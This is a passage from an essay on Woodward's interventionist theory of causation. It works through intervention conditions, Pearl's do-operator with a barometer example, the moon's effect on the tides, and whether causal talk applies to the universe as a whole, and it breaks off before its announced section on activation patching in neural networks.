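# Woodward's interventionist account of causation, applied to cosmology without experiments and to activation patching in neural networks

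## What counts as an intervention and what a causal claim says

The interventionist account of causation holds that X causes Y if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X. An intervention is, roughly, a change to X that could affect Y only through X. The American philosopher James Woodward stated the account most fully in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and philosophers have applied it mostly to the life and social sciences, where researchers can run only some of the experiments they would like. Cosmologists, by contrast, make causal claims about a universe that nobody can alter. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, can overwrite any value inside a network and rerun it on the same input.

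The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation that reaches us from every direction in the sky and has been travelling since the universe became transparent, about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A cosmological parameter is a number in cosmologists' model of the universe as a whole, such as the present expansion rate or the density of ordinary matter. In a neural network, an activation is a value, or a list of values, that the network computes internally while processing an input. An attention head is a component of the networks behind language models that carries information from some positions in the input text to others. Activation patching is the method of overwriting an activation to see how the output changes. Researchers often measure that change with the logit difference, which is the network's score for one answer minus its score for a competing answer.

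### Causes as means to their effects

Someone who wants to prevent a disease needs to know whether a factor causes it or merely accompanies it, because removing a factor that merely accompanies the disease won't prevent it. Manipulability theories of causation start from the idea that a cause X is a potential means of changing its effect Y. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward counts it as a merit of these theories that they make clear why people care about the difference between cause and correlation. X and Y are variables, meaning quantities or properties that can take different values in the same system, such as air pressure or the output of one network component.

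Older versions of the theory centred on human action. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if and only if a free agent could use A as an effective means to B. They wanted a reductive definition of causation, one that does not already rely on the concept. For this to work, people had to be able to understand agency without first understanding causation. Menzies and Price argued that this understanding comes from the experience, familiar to everyone from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another.

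That starting point is hard to apply to causes that nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody has ever moved a continental plate. Menzies and Price answer that the earthquake resembles, in its intrinsic and non-causal features, situations that people can manipulate, such as the artificial models seismologists use to simulate the movement of plates. Woodward objects, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, that a small model can look like the real thing and still miss processes that become important only at the larger scale. The model resembles the fault in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the reduction relies on the notion of causation it was meant to define.

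The early universe is an even harder case, because for a time after the Big Bang it was too hot for atoms and molecules to exist, and so for anything recognisable as an agent. It is quite unclear what situation we would be imagining if we said that a condition of that time caused a later one because a human being who altered the earlier condition would have altered the later one.

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that Woodward is no better placed than an agency theorist. Price argues that everyone extends causal talk to the inside of the sun and to distant galaxies, and that whatever principles justify this for Woodward, such as physical symmetries, also justify it for an agency theorist. He also compares causes to colours, since sunsets were red before anyone existed to see them, although the concept of red depends on human eyes. He no longer tries to reduce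 causation to agency, and instead wants to explain how creatures who act came to think in causal terms. This seems a fair answer to the question of how people infer causes in remote places. It helps less with the early universe, where the difficulty is saying what it means to suppose that an agent was there, and a definition that never mentions agents avoids that difficulty.

Another defect of agency theories is that a completely free action can still make a bad experiment. Repairing this defect leads directly to Woodward's definition of an intervention.

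### Woodward's four conditions

Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, but the barometer has no influence on the weather. Air pressure is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither causes the other. If an experimenter watches the pressure and freely chooses to turn the barometer's dial down whenever the pressure is low, storms will still reliably follow the low settings, even though the dial does not cause them.

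What the experimenter's act lacks is a certain kind of independence. Woodward and his co-author Christopher Hitchcock spell this out for a process I that changes X, where the aim is to find out whether X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

- **M1.** I is the only cause of X. It overrides whatever set X before, so that X now takes its value from I alone.
- **M2.** I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
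- **M3.** No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M4.** I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes a way to treat the barometer that satisfies them. Consult a random number generator, move the dial to a high or a low reading according to its output, and drive a nail through the dial to keep it there. The nail secures M1, since the pressure can no longer move the dial. A loose nail would not do: the reading would still carry some trace of the pressure, and with it some correlation with storms. The random number generator secures M3, the condition that the experimenter who watched the pressure broke, because in that case the pressure governed both the hand on the dial and the weather. And M4 rules out a cruder method,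 which is to make the barometer fall by lowering the air pressure of the whole region. Storms would then follow, but only because the manipulation had changed another of their causes on its way to the dial. (The method breaks M2 in spirit as well; the two conditions overlap.)

The clearest illustration of M2 comes from medicine. A researcher gives patients a drug that does nothing, and the patients recover faster because receiving treatment makes them hopeful. Giving the drug caused the faster recovery through hope, without any contribution from swallowing it. Random assignment does not help, because the problem comes from what the intervention does, not from how the researcher chose the patients. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of someone who waters a plant with a high-pressure hose. The hose may damage the plant, and its poor growth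 then tells us little about the effect of water. They add that some manipulations are hard to classify. Pouring a season's water on the plant on the last day will not make it grow, and one can describe this either as a failed intervention on the amount of water or as a sign that "amount of water" is too coarse a variable. They think the choice matters little, as long as one notices that the way a variable is set can matter as well as its value.

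M4 needs its exception because a cause can work by changing other causes of the same effect. If a drug cures patients by killing a bacterium, giving the drug changes the number of bacteria, which is itself a cause of recovery. Without the exception, M4 would forbid the change through which the drug works. M1 is stricter than some useful experiments require. Researchers who hand out random amounts of extra income do not replace the income people already have. Statisticians call this a soft intervention, meaning that it adds an outside source of variation to X and leaves the old causes of X in place.

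None of the four conditions requires a human agent. An intervention has to be exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the system being modelled, whereas an endogenous change arises from the variables inside it. When a natural process meets that standard, scientists call it a natural experiment. A human act can fail the standard even if it is deliberate, as the watchful experimenter's did. Woodward also doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention, or even that the laws of physics permit it, though the word "possible" in his definition has caused confusion. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds that an impossible intervention makes a causal claim false on Woodward's 2003 wording and ill-defined on his 2008 wording.

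### Observing a value and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps the two apart. In Pearl's framework each variable has its own equation,

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes and Uᵢ for the influence of everything it leaves out. To intervene is to delete this one equation, write Xᵢ = xᵢ in its place, and leave all the others as they were. Pearl writes do(X = x) for the result. This is a setting intervention: it assigns a variable a new value in a model, with no requirement that any process could bring the change about.

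The barometer shows what the notation is for. Let low pressure have probability 0.5. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when it is not, whatever the barometer does. Someone who sees the barometer fall should first work out how likely low pressure has become:

P(low pressure | barometer fell) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

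and from that the chance of a storm:

P(storm | barometer fell) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Someone who makes the barometer fall, with the nail and the random number generator, has deleted the equation that tied the reading to the pressure. The reading is no longer evidence about the pressure, which keeps its original probability of 0.5:

P(storm | do(barometer falls)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

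That is the overall rate of storms. When the barometer reads high without interference, the chance of a storm is 0.26, and when somebody fixes it there, the chance is again 0.5. The chance of a storm therefore differs by 0.48 between the two readings under observation, but not at all under intervention. Lowering the pressure itself by intervention would raise the chance of a storm from 0.2 to 0.8. An experimenter who set the dial to match the pressure would do worse than a passive observer. If the match were perfect, storms would follow 80 per cent of low settings and 20 per cent of high ones, a gap of 0.6 due entirely to the pressure.

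Ordinary conditional sentences have the same ambiguity. "If the barometer had fallen, there would probably have been a storm" is true if we reason back from the barometer reading to the pressure that must have produced it, then forward to the weather. Philosophers call this backtracking. The sentence is false if it describes what would have happened had an intervention lowered the reading. Only this second interpretation is an interventionist counterfactual, which states what Y would be if an intervention set X to a given value. Woodward ties causation to counterfactuals of this kind.

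P(Y | do(X = x)) combines the contribution of X with that of every other cause of Y at work in the situation. To measure the effect of X alone, one sets X to two different values and takes the difference between the resulting values of Y. That difference can depend on the circumstances. A fertiliser may help a watered plant a great deal but have no effect on a dry one, so a statement of the effect has to include the conditions under which it holds.

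### Total and direct effects

An effect can travel by more than one route. Let X influence Y directly and also by way of an intermediate variable Z:

Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

An intervention that raises X by one unit raises Z by b and Y by a + bc. The sum a + bc is the total effect of X on Y, meaning the effect along all routes. Finding the direct effect takes two interventions, one that fixes Z so that X no longer affects it, and a separate one that raises X by one unit. Y then changes by a. If a equals −bc, the effects along the two routes cancel, and intervening on X alone does not change Y.

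Woodward illustrates the cancellation with a well-known example. Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots), but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes thrombosis. Suppose the two influences balance exactly. Then the pill is not a total cause of thrombosis, since giving or withholding it makes no difference to the risk. It is still a direct cause, because the pill does change a woman's risk if some independent means fixes whether she is pregnant. Both claims are true, and they seem to conflict only when "cause" is used without specifying which interventions are meant.

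Direct causation in this sense is relative to a choice of variables. In a model that contains only the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, the pill has a direct effect on thrombosis. If we add the chemical change in the blood through which the pill acts, and hold it fixed along with pregnancy, the direct effect may disappear even though nothing in the patient has changed.

Backup systems require similar care. Geneticists sometimes find that one group of genes produces a trait and a second, normally silent group takes over if the first stops working. Disabling only the first group leaves the trait unchanged, so a geneticist who stopped there would wrongly conclude that those genes had nothing to do with it. To test each group's effect, the geneticist can vary the main group while holding the backup inactive, then disable the main group and vary the backup.

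### Is the definition circular?

M1 requires the intervention variable I to cause X, and the other three conditions all concern causes of Y or of I. Woodward therefore defines causation in terms of interventions, which he defines in terms of causation. He accepts that this makes his account non-reductive. It will not explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts.

Woodward denies that the circle is vicious. To find out by experiment whether the barometer causes storms, one has to know that the nail fixed the dial, that the random number generator works independently of the pressure, and that hammering does not bring on bad weather. All of this is causal knowledge, but one can have it without knowing whether the barometer causes storms. He adds that some such characterisation of an intervention has to exist, because people do discover causes by experiment, and they could not if they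 had to know what X does to Y before they could recognise an intervention on X. His definition has an advantage over Pearl's here, at least on one reading, because Pearl requires an intervention to leave every other mechanism intact, and this seems to include any mechanism that leads from X to Y.

The account also has consequences that rival theories reject, so it cannot be empty. One rival view says that a continuous physical process carrying energy or some other conserved quantity must link a cause to its effect. A gardener who fails to water a plant sends no energy towards it and, on that view, does not cause its death. On Woodward's account the failure is a cause, since an intervention that made the gardener water the plant would have saved it. Similarly, in the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose switches on the production of the enzyme that digests it by disabling a molecule that would otherwise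 block production. No energy passes from the lactose to the enzyme, but biologists still call the relation causal.

In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, Baumgartner grants that the paired definitions are informative but argues that nobody could use them to discover causes. To show that I is an intervention on X, one must show that I causes X. By the definition, that requires finding a possible intervention on I, which must itself be shown to cause I, and so on without end. He would rather treat causation as primitive, as Pearl does, or define it without interventions.

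Two other critics, Clark Glymour and Henk de Regt, concluded that an account with such a regress cannot give the meaning of "cause" at all. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013) disagree in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, where they compare the account to a definition of "law". A law is a rule that the legislature has enacted, and a legislature is a body that the laws empower to enact rules. These definitions don't say how to identify the first law, but they may still give the full meaning of the word. The regress does leave unexplained how anyone acquires a first piece of causal knowledge. Gijsbers and de Bruin propose that children begin with the agency notion, learning what their own actions bring about, and later generalise it into Woodward's. On this proposal, Menzies and Price described the origin of the concept, but its present content is broader.

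This division seems right. Baumgartner's regress is an objection to the view that we must justify each causal belief by applying the definition without relying on any prior causal beliefs. Woodward holds instead that every method of causal reasoning needs some causal premises to start from. The drawback is that an experiment supports a conclusion about X and Y only for someone who already has reason to believe that the manipulation met the four conditions.

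### What a claim means and what supports it

An anonymous referee objected to Woodward that seeing whether Y changes under an intervention on X may be a good way to find out whether X causes Y, but does not capture what causing is. Woodward replied that the objection would be fair if there were some independent account of causation for the intervention to be a test of, but he sees none. For Y to change under an appropriate intervention "just is what it is for X to cause Y". Although this sounds like a metaphysical claim, Baumgartner notes that Woodward said in a later exchange that his definitions carried no metaphysical implications. This section needs only the more modest reading, that the account gives the content of a causal claim, meaning what somebody who makes it is committed to.

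What a causal claim says is separate from its warrant, the grounds for believing it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen anyone randomly assigned to smoke. On Woodward's account, their belief commits them to a prediction about what such an experiment would show, but they need not have run one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has charged interventionists with operationalism, the doctrine that a claim makes sense only where one particular test of it is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a causal claim has a truth value whenever the matching counterfactual has one, whether or not anyone can perform the intervention, and that purely observational data can confirm the claim.

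Distinguishing a causal claim's content from its warrant also shows where observation can be insufficient. Suppose either that Y causes both X and Z, or that X causes Y and Y causes Z. Woodward points out that, under the usual assumptions linking causes to probabilities, all three variables vary together in both arrangements, and X and Z become independent once the value of Y is known. Observing these dependencies therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two arrangements. The claims still differ in content, because an intervention on Y would change X in the first arrangement but not in the second. Choosing between them without intervening requires another kind of evidence, such as whether X or Y came first.

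When a cosmologist says that the density of ordinary matter affected the pattern of warm and cool spots in the cosmic microwave background, the claim is about what the pattern would have been if an intervention had changed the density. The claim means the same thing whether or not anyone can change the density. Nobody ever will, so cosmologists need evidence for the claim that doesn't come from such an experiment.

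## Woodward's answer for causes that nobody can manipulate

Many causal claims outside cosmology also concern things that nobody can change. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, lists four responses open to a philosopher who ties causation to manipulation. The first is to treat "if someone manipulated X, Y would change" as automatically true whenever nobody can manipulate X, which clearly nobody wants. The second is to declare the claims meaningless. The third is to require only that people can manipulate other events of the same type, which is close to what Menzies and Price did when they compared an earthquake with seismologists' models. The fourth is to insist that every cause is manipulable in whatever sense the theory needs. Woodward's answer is closest to the fourth, so it depends largely on how weak a sense of "manipulable" he can defend.

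### The moon and the tides

Woodward's own example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the claim that the moon's gravitational attraction causes the tides. The moon pulls the near side of the earth slightly harder than the earth's centre, and the centre slightly harder than the far side, and this difference stretches the oceans along the line to the moon. Let M be the moon's mass, d its distance from the earth's centre, r the earth's radius and G the gravitational constant. The difference in acceleration between the near side and the centre is

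GM/(d − r)² − GM/d² ≈ 2GMr/d³.

The approximation is good because r is about a sixtieth of d. With M = 7.35 × 10²² kg, d = 3.84 × 10⁸ m and r = 6.37 × 10⁶ m, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², roughly a nine-millionth of the acceleration of a falling stone. Doubling the moon's mass would double this to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ m/s². Halving its distance instead would multiply the original value by eight, to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ m/s². The height of the water at a particular beach also depends on the coastline and the sun, but the moon's contribution to the tidal force would change by these factors.

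On Woodward's account, counterfactuals like these are what the causal claim amounts to. The difficulty is that they describe interventions, and it is hard to see what could intervene on the moon. The obvious way to move it is to bring another massive body close to it, but that body would pull on the oceans too. A body as heavy as the earth would raise as large a tide as the moon does from about 1.7 million kilometres away, more than four times the moon's distance. If the intruder has mass m, lies at distance D and is in line with the moon, the combined tidal acceleration is

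2GMr/d³ + 2Gmr/D³.

The intruder changes d as intended, but it also adds the second term. This breaks condition M2, which forbids an intervention to affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Any later measurement of the tides would include both effects.

Woodward says only that every physically possible way of moving the moon may have this defect. He argues that the causal claim would still hold even if they all did, because Newton's theory gives us a principled way to work out what a clean change would do. In the formula, each body contributes its own term, so we can change d in the first term and leave the second at zero, even if any real process that changed d would also change the second term. For Woodward, an intervention counts as possible, even if it is physically impossible, when well-grounded theory lets us describe it coherently and work out reliably what would follow.

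Physicists often reason this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward mentions the Dirac delta function, which represents a blow that delivers a finite push in zero time. Presumably no real hammer strikes like that, but the mathematics is well behaved, and physicists use it to calculate what such a blow would do to a system.

The effect of changing "the moon's gravitational attraction" also depends on how it is changed. The moon's pull on the earth as a whole is GM/d², so quadrupling the moon's mass or halving its distance would quadruple the pull. But quadrupling the mass multiplies the tidal acceleration by four, while halving the distance multiplies it by eight. The tides change either way, so the causal claim is true, but working out by how much requires specifying which change is meant.

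### Setting the moon's gravity and being able to change it

A setting intervention needs no process to bring the change about, so using one would avoid the question of what might move the moon. Woodward contrasts this with a possibility-constrained intervention, which must also be possible in some stated sense before it can support a causal claim. The moon's gravity can count as a cause of the tides under both conceptions, provided that "possible" has Woodward's generous sense, but the two conceptions lead to different conclusions in other cases.

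The tidal formula itself provides an example. Write a for the tidal acceleration and solve for the moon's mass:

M = ad³/2Gr.

If we now set a to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ m/s², twice its actual value, the formula gives a mass of 1.47 × 10²³ kg, twice the moon's actual mass. But nobody thinks that stronger tides would make the moon heavier. Woodward credits this observation to Hitchcock. If setting a variable only means putting in a value and calculating what follows, we can calculate equally well in either direction, so we can't use the calculation to tell which variable is the cause.

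The possibility constraint restores the direction. People can change the tide in an estuary by building a barrage across it, without changing the moon. (Over very long periods the tides push the moon slowly outwards, but that separate process adds nothing to its mass.) A defender of setting interventions could reply that Pearl's equations already have a direction, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right, so setting the tide means deleting the tide's equation, not solving it for M. This describes Pearl's method fairly, but it means that the modeller had decided which variable was the cause before setting anything.

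The conceptions also lead to different conclusions in two cases from fundamental physics. In general relativity, Einstein's field equations relate the stress-energy tensor, which describes the distribution of matter and energy, to the metric, which describes the geometry of spacetime. One can set the stress-energy tensor to different values and calculate the metric. But specifying the stress-energy tensor already requires the metric, so it seems that nothing could affect the geometry only through a change in the matter. Woodward suggests that the relation is lawful but not causal. The example matters for cosmology because the same equations relate the density of matter to the expansion of space.

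The other case concerns entangled particles, whose spins remain correlated however far apart they are. A conservation law relates the two spins, so setting the value of one in the equation fixes the value of the other. But physicists commonly take certain theorems of quantum mechanics to imply that nobody can control one spin by intervening on the other. Most physicists deny that either spin causes the other, and the possibility constraint implies the same, although philosophers still dispute the matter.

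Using setting interventions therefore tends to imply causation wherever a law connects two quantities. Woodward offers this as a reason to prefer the possibility constraint, at least for people who doubt that causal concepts apply straightforwardly to fundamental physics. People without that doubt have less reason to be persuaded by the relativity example, and the backward calculation seems the better argument because it requires no view about fundamental physics. The conceptions also give different results for the state of the whole universe, since nothing outside the universe could intervene on it.

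### Variables that nothing could change

Some variables fail even Woodward's generous test. Suppose a variable called "animal" has the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten, so nobody can say what would follow if an intervention did it. Woodward thinks that changing a variable involves the same thing being able to have either value, as a particle can be in one place or another. On the possibility-constrained version of his account, then, being a raven does not cause a bird to be black.

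The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin both defended a restriction of this kind in 1986. The examples proposed for it include race, gender and species. Their complaint was that it is unclear what changing such a property would mean, not that the experiment would be impractical. By contrast, we understand what it would be for the moon to be closer, and the only obstacle is that there may be no process that would move it cleanly.

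The setting conception has no such restriction. Suppose X records whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, Y records whether it is warm-blooded or cold-blooded, and Y = X. Changing X in the equation changes Y, so being a kitten causes warm blood. Some philosophers think this is obviously right and count it in favour of setting interventions. Others find the claim unclear and would replace it with one about something that could change. For the raven, that means the genes and biochemical pathways that produce its pigment. Similarly, one might replace the claim that an applicant's gender caused an employer to reject her with a claim about the gender stated on the application form, which an experimenter can change without changing the rest of the form. The replacements identify what would have to be different for the outcome to be different. This extra information is a reason to prefer them,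 but it doesn't prove that the original claims are false.

Some related claims are unclear for the opposite reason, that the change can be made in too many ways. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised this problem about whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight through exercise or illness, and we would not expect the two to have the same effect on how long they live. The moon's attraction could also be changed in more than one way, but Newton's theory gives a definite answer for each.

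It is also unclear what Woodward should say about a claim that fails the test. Baumgartner applies Woodward's 2003 and 2008 wordings to the claim that every variable causes itself. No one can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, because changing the supposed cause is the same as changing the supposed effect. The 2003 wording makes the claim false, as most philosophers would expect, and the 2008 wording makes it ill-defined. For the raven, "ill-defined" seems the more natural verdict, so neither wording fits both cases.

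### Cartwright's complaint about a single test

Nancy Cartwright accuses interventionists of operationalism. Part of her complaint is that they refuse to speak of causes in some situations merely because they cannot test for them by intervening, even if everything else that matters is the same as in situations where they can.

The complaint doesn't fit Woodward's treatment of the moon, which he accepts as a cause although nobody can run the test. It comes closer to fitting the raven example, where he does consider withholding the concept of cause. But his reason is that nobody can say what the test would consist of, so there is no definite counterfactual for any test to settle.

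Cartwright also charges that the account is "monolithic". She thinks that several criteria, such as contact in space and time and the transfer of energy, bear on whether a relation is causal, and that different criteria matter for different claims. Woodward admits that he uses only one criterion, but replies that this is a fault only if another criterion conflicts with his in realistic cases and clearly gives the better answer. He finds no uncontroversial case of this kind in her work.

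The moon example gives Woodward some support. On one reading of Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space with no process in between. If that reading had been correct, anyone who required a continuous process from cause to effect would have had to deny that the moon causes the tides, even though the tides would still have depended on the moon's mass and distance according to the same formula. That denial would seem to serve no purpose. Cartwright could still be right that other criteria are useful evidence of causation, and Woodward need not dispute this.

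### Miracles in place of interventions

If nothing has to be able to carry out an intervention, one may wonder why a theory of causation should mention interventions. Reutlinger (2012) turns this worry into a dilemma in *Getting Rid of Interventions*. If we can state the meaning of causal claims without appealing to merely logically possible interventions, interventionism becomes just an ordinary counterfactual theory of causation. If we can't, he argues, these interventions lead us to evaluate the counterfactuals wrongly.

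For his alternative, Woodward borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its antecedent is true. In those worlds, a "miracle", meaning a small local violation of the laws of nature, usually brings about the antecedent. To evaluate the claim about the tides, we imagine that the moon is suddenly at half its distance and work out what follows from the laws of nature. No intruding body moves the moon there, so none adds its own pull on the sea.

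In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward replies that appealing to miracles doesn't reproduce all of his verdicts. It would count the kitten's species and the stress-energy tensor as causes, which his possibility constraint rules out. He admits that whether this counts for or against Reutlinger depends on what one thinks of those causal claims. The reply does little to defend the moon example, because miracles and Woodward's own account give the same verdict there.

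Woodward also argues that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracle, and this does apply to the moon. A miracle that halved the moon's distance and also drained the Pacific would not isolate the moon's effect on the tides. The miracle must change the tides only by way of the moon, which is condition M2 again. Reutlinger seems right that the moon example needs no process to carry out the intervention, but we still need Woodward's conditions on such a process to specify which imagined change is relevant.

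Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, uses the same device for another purpose. He objects that defining interventions in causal terms makes the account circular, and argues that causal models work just as well if miracles make the antecedents true. We could then still reasonably hope to define causation in non-causal terms.

Woodward has a stronger reply here, because the two methods can give different answers. Suppose a commander orders an attack by radio and sends a hundred runners with the same order. If none of the runners had arrived, the army would still have attacked, because the radio worked. An interventionist gets this result by stopping each runner separately and leaving the commander's order unchanged. On Lewis's theory, stopping the runners separately takes a hundred miracles, but preventing the commander from giving the order takes only one. With so many runners,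 the world with one miracle counts as more similar to ours, so the theory wrongly implies that the army would not have attacked. Woodward describes the general form of this case, in which one cause has a direct route to the effect and any number of indirect ones. A follower of Lewis could revise the similarity ranking so that the commander still gives the order, but it is not obvious how to do that without saying that the order causes the runners to arrive.

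Miracles raise another problem. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow points out that if the laws are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals have to reject one of two plausible claims about what would have been true if you had chosen differently: that no law of nature would have been violated, and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow wants to keep both, using a reading that holds fixed whatever is causally independent of your choice, which again relies on causal information.

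### Birth control pills and epilepsy

Reading "possible" as logically possible creates a different problem for the exact wording of Woodward's 2003 definition. The definition says that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if there is a possible intervention on X that will change Y while the other variables stay fixed. Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, applies this to birth control pills, which do not cause epilepsy. It is logically possible that giving people the pill would reliably change whether they have epilepsy, so the definition makes the pill a cause of epilepsy.

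This looks decisive as an objection to the wording. The natural repair is to ask what would happen if someone intervened, not whether the effect follows in some conceivable world. In his later work, Woodward reads an interventionist counterfactual as a claim about all interventions of the relevant kind within the background circumstances the model describes. In those circumstances, giving or withholding the pill makes no difference to epilepsy.

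Marcellesi argues that a counterfactual version has the same defect and that a stronger notion of possibility won't remove it. Physical possibility would be a poor choice for Woodward because it might exclude the moon as a cause. Marcellesi grants that Lewis's ranking of worlds might work, but it would make laws of nature essential to an account that was supposed to be attractive because it did without them. One could instead use the causal model to specify which interventions are relevant, but the definition of causation would then depend on the causal relations already in the model.

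Woodward has never promised a definition free of causal terms, so he can accept one that depends on some causal knowledge. But he can't accept one in which an arrow drawn by the modeller settles whether the pill causes epilepsy. A trial could settle that question instead. There will be no trial for the moon, so a law provides the answer.

### Laws, and what Newton's theory already contains

Some critics conclude that we should define causation in terms of laws. They hold that a counterfactual can't be "barely true", meaning true without anything in the actual world that makes it so. If laws make it true that the tides would change, we could explain causation by those laws and leave interventions out.

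Woodward thinks it is reasonable to expect a scientific explanation of why a counterfactual is true. If patients with some disease would be more likely to recover on a certain drug, some biochemistry presumably explains why. He regards the further claim that we can describe this biochemistry, or the laws behind it, without counterfactuals as a metaphysical doctrine that needs its own argument. He considers the most promising attempt to be a theory of laws that goes back to John Stuart Mill, Frank Ramsey and Lewis, which he has criticised elsewhere. He also allows that laws might give a better account of the content of causal claims even if nobody can define laws without counterfactuals.

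The tides illustrate a more direct objection to defining causation by laws. The equation relating the moon's mass to the tidal acceleration holds whichever variable we solve for, but the mass causes the acceleration and not the reverse. In a definition based on laws, the direction of causation would have to come from something else, perhaps the order of events in time. Interventionists get it from the fact that changing the tides with a barrage doesn't change the moon's mass.

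This also helps answer whether Newton's theory already contains the causal claim that Woodward uses it to support. It does as physicists normally understand it, because they read GM/d² as the acceleration that the moon's pull gives to other bodies. Anyone who accepts the theory on that reading has already accepted that the moon moves the sea. The counterfactual about a closer moon follows from this, so it can't be independent evidence for it. The equation by itself doesn't contain the causal claim, because it doesn't specify which quantity is the cause and which is the effect.

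The theory has evidence besides the tides, which makes the circle less worrying. In 1798 the English physicist Henry Cavendish intervened on the position of an attracting mass when he moved heavy lead balls from one side of a pair of small ones to the other and measured how far the small ones swung. To apply his result to the moon, we have to assume that the same law holds for much larger bodies over much greater distances. Woodward criticised Menzies and Price for a similar step, from seismologists' models to real earthquakes. But they wanted to define causation, so they needed a resemblance that they could describe without causal terms. Woodward can say that the same causal law applies in both cases and defend this with all the other evidence for the law.

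Philosophers disagree about whether that leaves Woodward with a theory of what causation is. Strandin argues that it does not. He finds Woodward's definition viciously circular, but keeps the part that gives a sufficient condition for causation. He treats that part as a theory of intervention, which helps to explain why manipulating things teaches us about causes. He acknowledges that this reduced theory does not give the meaning of causal claims, so it would not explain what we mean when we make one about the moon.

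Woodward's own emphasis has varied. Reutlinger's *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians* quotes a 2003 passage in which Woodward describes his project as an account of meaning that does not address causal inference. In the encyclopedia he also defends interventionism as methodology. Someone working with data from outside the laboratory should ask what a particular experiment would have shown, then look for a way to find out without performing it. An economist might look for an outside influence that changes X and could affect Y only through X, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. This defence does not depend on settling what causation is. The method has some use even for the moon, where asking which experiment we have in mind revealed that a fourfold increase in the moon's pull could mean tidal forces four or eight times as strong.

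## Whether a model of the whole universe leaves room for causes

Newton's theory can describe a world in which the moon is closer and everything else is as it was, which is why the moon can count as a cause of the tides. A model of the entire universe may have no "everything else" to hold fixed, and nothing left over to make the change. How much this matters depends on the causal claim. Claims about the universe come in three kinds:

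- **Total-state claims.** The complete state of the universe at one time causes its complete state at a later time.
- **Part-to-part claims.** One thing or process in the universe causes another, as when an exploding star makes a nearby gas cloud collapse.
- **Global-quantity claims.** A quantity that describes the universe as a whole has effects. For example, a faster expansion in the first few minutes would have left the universe with more helium.

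Philosophers have argued mostly about total-state claims, although cosmologists' explanations are usually part-to-part or global-quantity claims.

### An intervention with nowhere to come from

Judea Pearl wrote that if we include the whole universe in a model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". He added that scientists rarely do this. They usually study one piece of the world and treat the rest as background, which is where an outside intervention can come from. Pearl thought this division also gives causation its direction.

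Spelled out, the argument against total-state claims runs as follows:

1. X causes Y only if Y would change under some possible intervention on X.
2. An intervention on X comes from outside the system that X describes.
3. Nothing lies outside the universe.
4. So no intervention on the total state of the universe is possible, and the total state at one time does not cause the total state at another.

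Reutlinger calls this the open-systems argument. An open system is one that its surroundings can influence. In his version, it follows that causal claims about a closed system are neither true nor false.

The open-systems argument appeals to philosophers who follow Bertrand Russell. In 1913 Russell argued that fundamental physics has no use for causes. These philosophers agree, but they want to keep causes in biology and economics, so they have to explain how causes can be absent from the basic laws and present everywhere else. The argument's explanation is that a biologist studies a cell, whose surroundings can act on it, whereas fundamental physics, on this view, describes the whole universe, which has no surroundings.

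Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock both discussed Pearl's remark sympathetically in 2007. *Causation With a Human Face* (Woodward 2007) explores alternatives to the standard picture, in which the fundamental laws are causal and make the causal claims of other sciences true. Reutlinger considers Woodward's version of the open-systems argument the most developed and thinks Hitchcock's agrees with it. The two agree less closely about physics in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their 2007 essays as sceptical to varying degrees about causes in parts of physics, and Woodward's view had become more nuanced by 2016. Mathias Frisch argued in 2014 that both had underestimated how much classical physics, especially electromagnetism, relies on causal ideas.

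Of Woodward's four conditions, only M1 is a problem for total-state claims. Let X be the state of the universe at noon and Y its state at one o'clock. Because X leaves nothing out, anything that happened before noon can affect Y only through X. M2 and M3 therefore hold automatically, and there is no other cause at noon for M4 to protect. This also rules out confounders, the usual obstacle to causal knowledge. But M1 requires something to override whatever set X before. If the laws are deterministic, the state at eleven o'clock set X, and anything that overrode it would have to come from outside the universe or break a law.

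Part-to-part claims escape the argument. A gas cloud has surroundings, and the exploding star is among them.

### Setting the total state in a model

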